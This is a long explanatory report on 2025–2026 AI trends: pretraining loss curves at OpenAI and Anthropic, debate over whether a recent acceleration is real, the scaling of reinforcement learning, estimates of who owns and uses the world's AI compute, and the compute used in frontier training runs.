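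GPT-4.5 shows that better pretraining helps too. Its loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and it scores 10 points higher, although neither is a reasoning model. But o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a worse loss. These figures don't include a model with GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's later training, which would be a useful comparison. If that model scored 159, the two gains would add up. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that it might score higher, and then part of the gain could not be attributed to either stage alone.

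The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The timing fits Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers began to focus on reinforcement learning.

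Even so, pretraining methods may have improved while the loss curve stayed flat. A developer with a more efficient method can either lower the loss or reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI sold GPT-4o at a much lower price than GPT-4, which suggests that it used some of its progress to cut costs. The chart shows losses but not the compute used to reach them, so improvements of this kind don't appear in it. Mowshowitz's conclusion is therefore persuasive about why the best models became more capable, but less so about where research succeeded.

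OpenAI's losses fall steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, analysed the 13 models on the chart. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model, which they left out of the fit, reached a loss of 0.732 in November.

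Anthropic's curve also becomes steeper, but by less. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (0.279). It fell by about 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) and the internal model in November. That is a little over twice as fast, and even this may be too high, since it compares a released model with one that is still internal.

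### Is the steep fall real?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that there is little held-out text.

One possible cause is a change in how models split text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 270. If another tokenizer splits the file into 270 longer tokens and the model predicts the whole file equally well, the average loss rises 11% to 1.00. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer tokens, so an uncorrected chart would hide some improvement around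 2024. That could make the early part of the curve too flat, but it would not explain a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, instead of the number of tokens, would remove this problem. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested such a measure when he published a result for the company's MAI-2 Base. Microsoft used OpenAI's test set, with permission, and uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI. The model's log-perplexity was 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the best available comparison between companies, because another developer ran the test and got a plausible result, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's figures for its own models.

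The choice of text may matter more. The test measures how well a model predicts one company's code, so a developer who adds more code to the training data would expect a better score even if the model improved little at anything else. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's test set would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. He chose it because his company relies on it most today. Scoring every model on the same text partly cancels out random differences between passages, but a small sample from a single source can still favour some models over others.

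Details of training can also make a model's loss look worse without harming its performance after reinforcement learning. Jiqizhixin lists several examples from Kaplan's post, including how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, additional training objectives, and differences in format between the training text and the test text. A change in these details around the start of 2026 could therefore change the slope of the loss curve.

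The curve may also mix new models with old ones that have been trained further. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of large training runs, guesses that both companies continue to pretrain existing models between releases. If so, two neighbouring points on the chart might be the same model at different stages of training, and the curve would partly reflect accumulated compute.

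Anthropic's results also show a faster fall in 2026, even though they come from a different company and use a different test set and unit of measurement. This makes it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact, but the results support a modest acceleration better than a sevenfold one.

### How much is a lower loss worth?

Even if the fall is real, it is hard to convert into effective compute, because the lowest possible loss on the test set is unknown. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, but this floor is still above zero because programmers make choices that no model could foresee. If the floor is 0.6, the gap between it and the loss of OpenAI's models shrank from 0.304 for o1 to 0.161 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 29% of the gap, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for ordinary text, that fall is equivalent to using about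 70 times the compute. With a floor of 0.3, the same fall in loss is equivalent to only about 6 times the compute.

Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. He attributes OpenAI's acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to AI systems doing the research. He doesn't say how much came from research and how much from compute. Kaplan puts more weight on methods. Jiqizhixin reports him saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

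Loss also has no fixed relationship to what a model can do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low perplexity does not prove accuracy. For instance, a model that learned to predict a common misconception may have a low loss on text that repeats it. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics arrived with a model at 0.76, but post-training was improving at the same time, so the lower loss was not necessarily the cause.

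The table of scores shows how unreliable the conversion from loss to AECI is. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and AECI rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.141 fall in loss between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points. AECI rose by only 27, even though later training presumably improved as well.

Capability also grew no faster when loss was falling quickly. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's AECI score rose by about 24 points a year with almost no change in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it rose by about 17 points a year while loss fell quickly. According to Jiqizhixin, METR also found no acceleration in the ECI comparable to the faster decline in OpenAI's loss.

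METR has since suggested an explanation, which the Swedish site Techkoll describes in *METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Perplexity measures one prediction at a time, while a capability index can include what a model gains from a long chain of reasoning. The index could then rise steadily if better use of long reasoning drove progress in 2024 and 2025 and better pretraining drove it in 2026. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that received less review than its usual reports.

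The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reads the trends differently in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. He argues that the industry's apparent acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled its rate. Many people attribute Anthropic's change to the help its researchers get from coding agents, but nostalgebraist suggests that it may be the same jump from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

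Kaplan's figures neither confirm nor rule this out. The 7.6-point rise from Claude 3.6 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at equal loss, shows that later training was already improving Anthropic's models in early 2025. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, the score rose another 29 points and the loss fell by 0.029. Both stages changed over that period, and the published numbers are not enough to divide the gain between them.

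### Will the gains from later training run out?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argued that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute to improve models. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, which showed how scores on mathematics problems rose with training compute and with inference compute, the compute used to answer. Raising the score from about 20% to about 80% took roughly 100 times as much inference compute. He estimated from the slope of the training chart that the same improvement would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

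He concluded that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make use of longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. If longer reasoning accounts for most of the gain, each advance makes the best performance more expensive to deliver.

Ord also argued that the early gains took little extra compute only because reinforcement learning started from a small base. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds about 9% to total training compute. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Developers could therefore scale up reinforcement learning very quickly for a year or two, but they cannot continue at that pace without much larger training budgets.

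The S-curves of Khatri and colleagues give Ord some support, since they show that returns eventually level off for a given model and recipe. They also show that using a larger model can extend the gains, because the larger model had a higher ceiling and reached the smaller model's level with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Ord's estimate comes from a single early reasoning model and one type of problem, and later recipes may be considerably more efficient.

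In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* responded to the argument about running costs. The strength of that argument depends largely on how long a given result stays expensive. A model may need 100,000 tokens of reasoning the first time it solves a type of problem, but developers can then train its successor on the successful solutions, so that it needs fewer tokens, or distil the ability into a smaller model. The sixfold yearly fall in training compute that Ho and colleagues estimated suggests how quickly costs can drop after a capability first appears, although it doesn't measure the cost of inference.

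Ord could be right about the frontier even if the cost of any particular ability falls quickly, because new results could still be expensive. The gains had not run out by November 2026, when Anthropic's best internal model scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. But that model also had a lower pretraining loss, and its score doesn't show how much reinforcement learning or reasoning Anthropic used to achieve it.

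## Who owns and who uses the world's AI compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, some of which build competing models, so a ranking of chip owners looks quite different from a ranking of chip users. At the end of 2025, five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute, and the five leading US developers used roughly 38% of the compute then in operation. The usage figure is less reliable because it depends on guesses about how Google and Meta divide their chips among their own businesses.

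### Measuring chips in a common unit

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit (low-precision) numbers. The TPUv7, which Google designs for itself, is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e (Epoch AI, 2026).

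The unit measures a chip's rated speed. Two chips with the same rating can run a finished model at different speeds, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that performance at this task can improve much more than the ratings suggest. The unit also counts idle chips the same as busy ones.

### Who owns the chips?

The largest data-centre owners, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100e, of which about 3.7 million came from its own TPUs and 1.2 million from Nvidia chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e in total, so the 71% share implies that Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together owned roughly 7 million.

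To make these estimates, Epoch AI uses the quarterly revenue reported by Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's TPUs) to work out how many chips of each type they delivered. It then divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI labels buyers outside the main groups "Other", and together they hold a significant minority of the total.

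A chip in a cloud company's data centre counts as the cloud company's, whoever rents it. Companies that rent chips may also rent them out to others. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, earned 45% of its revenue in early 2026 from one customer, almost certainly Microsoft. Microsoft rents out some of the capacity it gets from such companies to its own customers. Outside investors can also share ownership, as they do with some of the data centres built for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI.

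Some chips that count as sold are not yet running. A chipmaker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and installation can then take weeks or months. In May 2025, CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months. Overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's new GB200 systems for longer than that in early 2025.

When the stock of chips triples in a year, even a short delay before new chips start running has a large effect on how much compute is in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

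### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the compute available to five developers for research, training and serving customers. The figures include chips a developer rents and exclude chips its parent company rents to others. A chip that Google owns and Anthropic uses therefore counts once, under Anthropic.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
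|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figures for electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its electrical power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements about two data centres |

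The SpaceXAI figure consists mostly of 554,000 H100e in the company's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres in and around Memphis. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the total slightly higher, at 635,000, because it assumes a one-in-three chance that part of the next phase of Colossus 2 was already running.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to a number of chips

Of the five, only OpenAI has published its capacity over several years, though in units of electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power to H100e, Epoch AI needs to know what the power figure covers, which chips OpenAI uses and how much power each draws.

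The 1.9 GW could be the power for computing equipment alone or for the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI gives the first reading a 90% chance, partly because the second would imply a surprisingly small fleet of just over 1 million H100e. After small adjustments for rounding and possible errors, its median estimate for computing equipment is 1,950 megawatts (MW).

OpenAI hasn't published a list of its chips either. It mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year have the same mix as Nvidia's sales about a quarter earlier.

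An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a megawatt supports about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. With about three chips of the H100's generation for every two Blackwells, the average is around 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.84 million H100e for 1,950 MW. Epoch AI's full model also includes older A100 chips, which provide less compute per megawatt, and its median is 1.74 million.

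OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power use because newer chips perform more computation per watt. Its power use tripled each year, while its compute rose from about 103,000 H100e in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years.

As a check, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud compute spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A smooth growth curve fitted to those totals gives an annual spending rate of about $24 billion at the end of December 2025. At about $1.70 per H100e-hour, that pays for 1.64 million H100e running all year, which is Epoch AI's median from this method. This is close to the 1.74 million estimated from power, but the interval is wide, at 1.14 to 2.41 million, because exactly what OpenAI pays is not public. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies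 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000.

OpenAI's total of 1.74 million probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them could raise the total by up to about 25%. Anthropic's figure does include the chips on which Amazon and Google run Claude for their customers, because Anthropic pays for them. This use was about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Counting both companies in the same way would therefore make the gap between them somewhat wider.

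### Weaker evidence about Anthropic

The figure for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 GW, comes from an internal OpenAI memo for investors. OpenAI had a reason to make its own lead look large, and it may not have known the true number. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 accounted for about half of the power and provided 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the other chips. Multiplying the average of 865 by about 1,380 MW gives 1.19 million H100e. The total depends little on the exact mix, since raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers it by only 15%.

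Information about individual data centres makes a total above 1 million plausible for Anthropic. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, had another 200,000. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs.

Anthropic's spending fits the memo's estimate less well. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, but the memo puts its power at 74% of OpenAI's. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) reports $7.3 billion from a leaked filing, which would still be only 45%. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and its TPUs and Trainium chips are probably cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. The memo's figure may also be too high.

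### Google DeepMind and Meta

The total number of chips that Google and Meta own is fairly well known, but the share used by Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab is not. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of them were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute served its cloud business that year. That half includes chips rented to outside companies, such as Anthropic, but also chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers.

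Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which also runs Google's advertising, search and translation systems. The average, 46%, is applied to the total of 3.4 million to get the 1.58 million in the table. The guess for the cloud half is based on businesses using Gemini less than Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. The main evidence for the other half is that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported nearly $17 billion of central costs in 2025, mostly for AI research. That is about 90% of OpenAI's research and development budget, and Google pays less than OpenAI for compute.

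The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that 40% of Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. That is hard to reconcile with half going to the cloud business, because running Gemini for consumers would then leave almost nothing for advertising and search. If DeepMind had a third of Google's running chips, it had 1.1 million H100e, slightly less than the median estimate for Anthropic. If it had two-thirds, it had 2.3 million, well ahead of OpenAI. The published numbers therefore aren't enough to determine which developer had the most compute.

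Meta's chips present the same problem. About 1.7 million H100e of its 2.3 million were running, and Epoch AI attributes 52% of those to Meta Superintelligence Labs, plus about 90,000 H100e that Meta rented. Most of the rest ran the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's investment would go to its core business, and analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 thought these recommendation systems used 50–60% of its chips. Later that year, however, Meta hired many leading researchers and promised them a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives an interval of 33% to 80% for the lab's share and describes its estimate as rough.

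### The five developers' share

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. The share this represents depends mainly on how many of the world's chips were running.

| World total, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Five developers' share |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 | 31% |
| Running, after a one-quarter delay | 16 | 38% |
| Running, after a two-quarter delay | 12 | 51% |

The 51% is probably a little too high. If installation took two quarters across the industry, Google and Meta also had fewer chips running than the 51% assumes. Lowering the estimates for their labs accordingly reduces the five developers' total to about 5.6 million and their share to 47%. The 31% is too low as a measure of use, because it compares running chips with a total that may include chips not yet installed.

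Errors in the individual estimates also affect the total. The lower ends of all five intervals add up to 27% of 16 million, and the upper ends add up to 55%. Both extremes are unlikely because all five estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably had less than half of the world's AI compute seems sound.

Under the one-quarter assumption, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the running compute. Their share was growing, since OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled.

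### What the rest of the compute does

Under the one-quarter assumption, nearly 10 million running H100e were not part of any of the five developers' efforts. Nobody has published a full breakdown of how owners and renters used this compute.

Recommendation systems probably use a large share of AI compute. Many now use the same Transformer design as language models, and Meta trains its largest on thousands of chips. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising, so even a small improvement in choosing which advertisements to show people can pay for a lot of hardware. Google has an advertising business of similar size, along with search, maps and self-driving cars.

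Smaller developers rent chips to train their own language models, and many companies run open models that anyone can download. Others use AI chips to generate images and sound, control robots or study biology. Microsoft and Amazon also have AI labs, which could be large, but Epoch AI has little information about them. Cloud companies running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers may use up to another 5% of the world's AI compute.

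Some of this compute could move to frontier developers if they paid enough. A cloud company can rent its chips to a new customer when a contract ends. Meta is less likely to give up the chips that run its recommendation systems, because those systems support its main source of income.

### Renting from competitors

New companies rent because they lack the money and credit history to buy chips and build data centres on this scale, as Muppidi and Huang describe in *Future in motion*. Renting let OpenAI and Anthropic grow quickly, but it costs more than owning. Epoch AI roughly estimates that an hour of an H100e costs Google less than $1, because Google uses its own TPUs and pays no cloud company's profit margin. Typical rental contracts in August 2025 cost $1.30 to $1.60 an hour.

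Anthropic also depends on its suppliers for sales. Google, Amazon and Microsoft's cloud services brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Amazon also owns roughly 9% of Anthropic. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and warns that they can see its commercial terms and could favour their own models.

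A shortage of rented compute has already limited what Anthropic can sell. As its programming tool became popular in 2025, the company had to restrict free use of its products and raise some prices.

Anthropic has since started a programme called Anthropic Direct to gain more control over its compute supply. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) says that under the programme, Anthropic obtains chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and installs them in rented data centres. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* adds that Anthropic began signing purchase and lease agreements for it around the end of September 2026. The programme makes Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies, though outside partners still provide the buildings and power.

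### Spending in 2026

Epoch AI has not yet published H100e estimates for the end of 2026, but spending shows how quickly both companies have expanded.

| Period | Anthropic's spending on compute | OpenAI's spending on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8–7.3 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 2026 | $8.95 billion in the first half, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter | about $50 billion planned for the year |

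The third-quarter figure comes from Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It amounts to almost $40 billion a year, about 90 times what Anthropic spent in 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives OpenAI's growth as threefold a year. If Anthropic spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for 2026 would be about $29 billion. That would be 58% of OpenAI's planned spending, up from 42–45% in 2025.

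The number of chips Anthropic uses has probably grown more slowly than its recent spending, because prices have risen. Epoch AI reported that hourly chip prices had risen about 30% by May 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter because customers wanted more than it could supply, and that it paid much higher prices than under its long-term contracts.

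Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 GW of electrical power in 2026, at least 2.5 times the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo. If the 3.5 GW is for computing equipment, it would power about 3 million H100e at the efficiency of the 2025 fleet, and more if the new chips are more efficient. Anthropic's prospectus lists the types of chip the company uses but gives neither the number of each nor the total power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

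### Developers that rent from one another

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Until then, SpaceX's own AI developer had used Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (about 280,000 H100e). After further agreements, Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month, but Anthropic can withdraw with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

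Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they provide about 280,000 H100e, and the price works out to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, around three times the typical contract price in August 2025. Contract length and extra services may explain part of the difference, but Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, probably would not pay this much if it had spare chips.

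Because of these deals, the ownership figures are a poor guide to who can train large models. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. Subtracting Colossus 1 leaves about 1.1 million for its own developer, and subtracting Google's chips leaves about 0.8 million. The true figure could be lower because Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2, or higher because SpaceX is still adding chips there.

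Google now rents out TPUs to Anthropic and rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX. Meta has signed contracts to rent compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and may begin to rent out some of its own. Compute can therefore move from one developer to another within months, much faster than anyone can build a new data centre.

### The split by country

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. These shares come largely from customs records. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), which cites Epoch AI, adds that the US share is growing.

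Chips may be in a different country from the company that owns or uses them. American hyperscalers have data centres in many countries, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. The 10% figure therefore excludes compute that Chinese developers use to train models in foreign data centres.

The figures for China are also less certain than those for the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and Chinese sources disclose little. The estimates of chip ownership leave out chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. Even 100,000 H100s would be only 0.5% of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end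 of 2025, so smuggling would have to be many times larger to close much of the gap between China and the United States.

There is no comparable estimate for individual Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. Epoch AI's figures on use cover only the five American developers, because its researchers know the American industry best, and its ownership figures combine all Chinese buyers in one category. If about 10% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was in China, the country had roughly 2 million H100e in total, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

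## How much compute goes into training a frontier model?

A developer's largest training run uses only a small part of its chips. At typical efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 37,000 H100s for three months. OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to do the same work in two days. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100 equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, far less than the historical trend would suggest.

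### Estimating the size of a run

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can estimate the training compute with the 6ND rule. Otherwise, researchers estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that training achieves.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to compare the two methods. Its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training took 30.8 million H100-hours, and an H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, so utilisation was about 35%. Most of the remaining capacity goes unused while chips wait for data from memory or other chips.

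For closed models, several of these inputs may be guesses. xAI trained Grok 3 in a data centre that opened with 100,000 H100s. Running all of them for three months at 35% utilisation would give 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but outsiders can't easily check the running time or the utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that training the next model, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Estimates for GPT-4.5 differ much more. Toby Ord writes in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10²⁶. Mertens and colleagues used a figure 20 times higher for GPT-4.5, so they may have overestimated compute's contribution.

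| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.2 × 10²³ | Published size and data |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimates |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Published size and data |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 2 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁷ | Outside estimates |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate |

### Growth of four to five times a year

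Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Growth in the table falls within that range, at about 4.4-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

Training compute has grown because developers have used more chips, faster chips and longer runs, and the effects of these changes multiply. If a developer uses twice as many chips, each 1.4 times as fast, for 1.5 times as long, training compute rises 4.2-fold. In Epoch AI's breakdown of growth since 2018, the number of chips was the largest factor.

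This trend describes the largest training runs of each period. For several years the most capable model was usually the one trained with the most compute, but the trend doesn't imply that this is always true.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between inference and research (which includes every training run) in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments, and only a minority to the final training runs of released models.

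Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that the same pattern appears at other developers. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, which Tom's Hardware used to estimate how the company divides its compute spending.

| Anthropic's spending on compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
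| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

The share of Anthropic's compute going to training, research and internal use rose from about half to two-thirds, even though revenue grew 14-fold and customers wanted more compute than the company could supply. Anthropic was therefore giving up some sales to keep chips for its own work.

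The prospectus doesn't separate experiments from final runs, but we can roughly estimate the split. At the efficiency of Llama 3.1 405B, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 81 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $160 million, so $5.93 billion would pay for 37 such runs in six months. Anthropic released far fewer models than that, and most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP each.

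Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. If utilisation were a third as high, the money would still pay for 12 runs. Some of the money went to larger models, to models Anthropic had not yet released and to employees' everyday use of Claude. Even so, final runs probably accounted for a minority of the total.

### Why research needs so much compute

Suppose a developer tests 100 ideas in runs that each use 1/200 as much compute as the planned final run. It then repeats the ten best at 1/20 of the final run's compute and the two best at a quarter. Each round uses half as much compute as the final run, so the three rounds together use one and a half times as much. The total may be higher still, since the developer may abandon a model or start again after finding a better method.

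Smaller tests would use less compute, but a method's advantage can grow or shrink with scale, so researchers have to repeat promising experiments at several sizes. The largest tests grow along with the final run. In Khatri and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning, the longest run took less than a quarter of the study's total GPU-hours.

Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview in an investment firm's publication, describes a similar process at Anthropic. Researcher Ted Moskovitz says promising results go to the people who decide on the big training runs, and the aim is to reduce uncertainty before committing the compute. A failed experiment can be worth running if it prevents a much larger mistake.

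AI systems now also use compute to do the research. Anthropic uses Claude to run experiments, prepare training data and write code. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of this internal use rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April, it passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares.

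Anthropic calculated that value at the prices it charges customers, which are much higher than its costs. It keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, so a dollar's worth of internal use might cost about 15 cents. The growth is still remarkable. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, also valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month.

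The figure for a model's final training run excludes all of this compute. An expert panel convened by California's governor recommended in November 2026 that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 six months later. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which would break the pattern of earlier GPT models.

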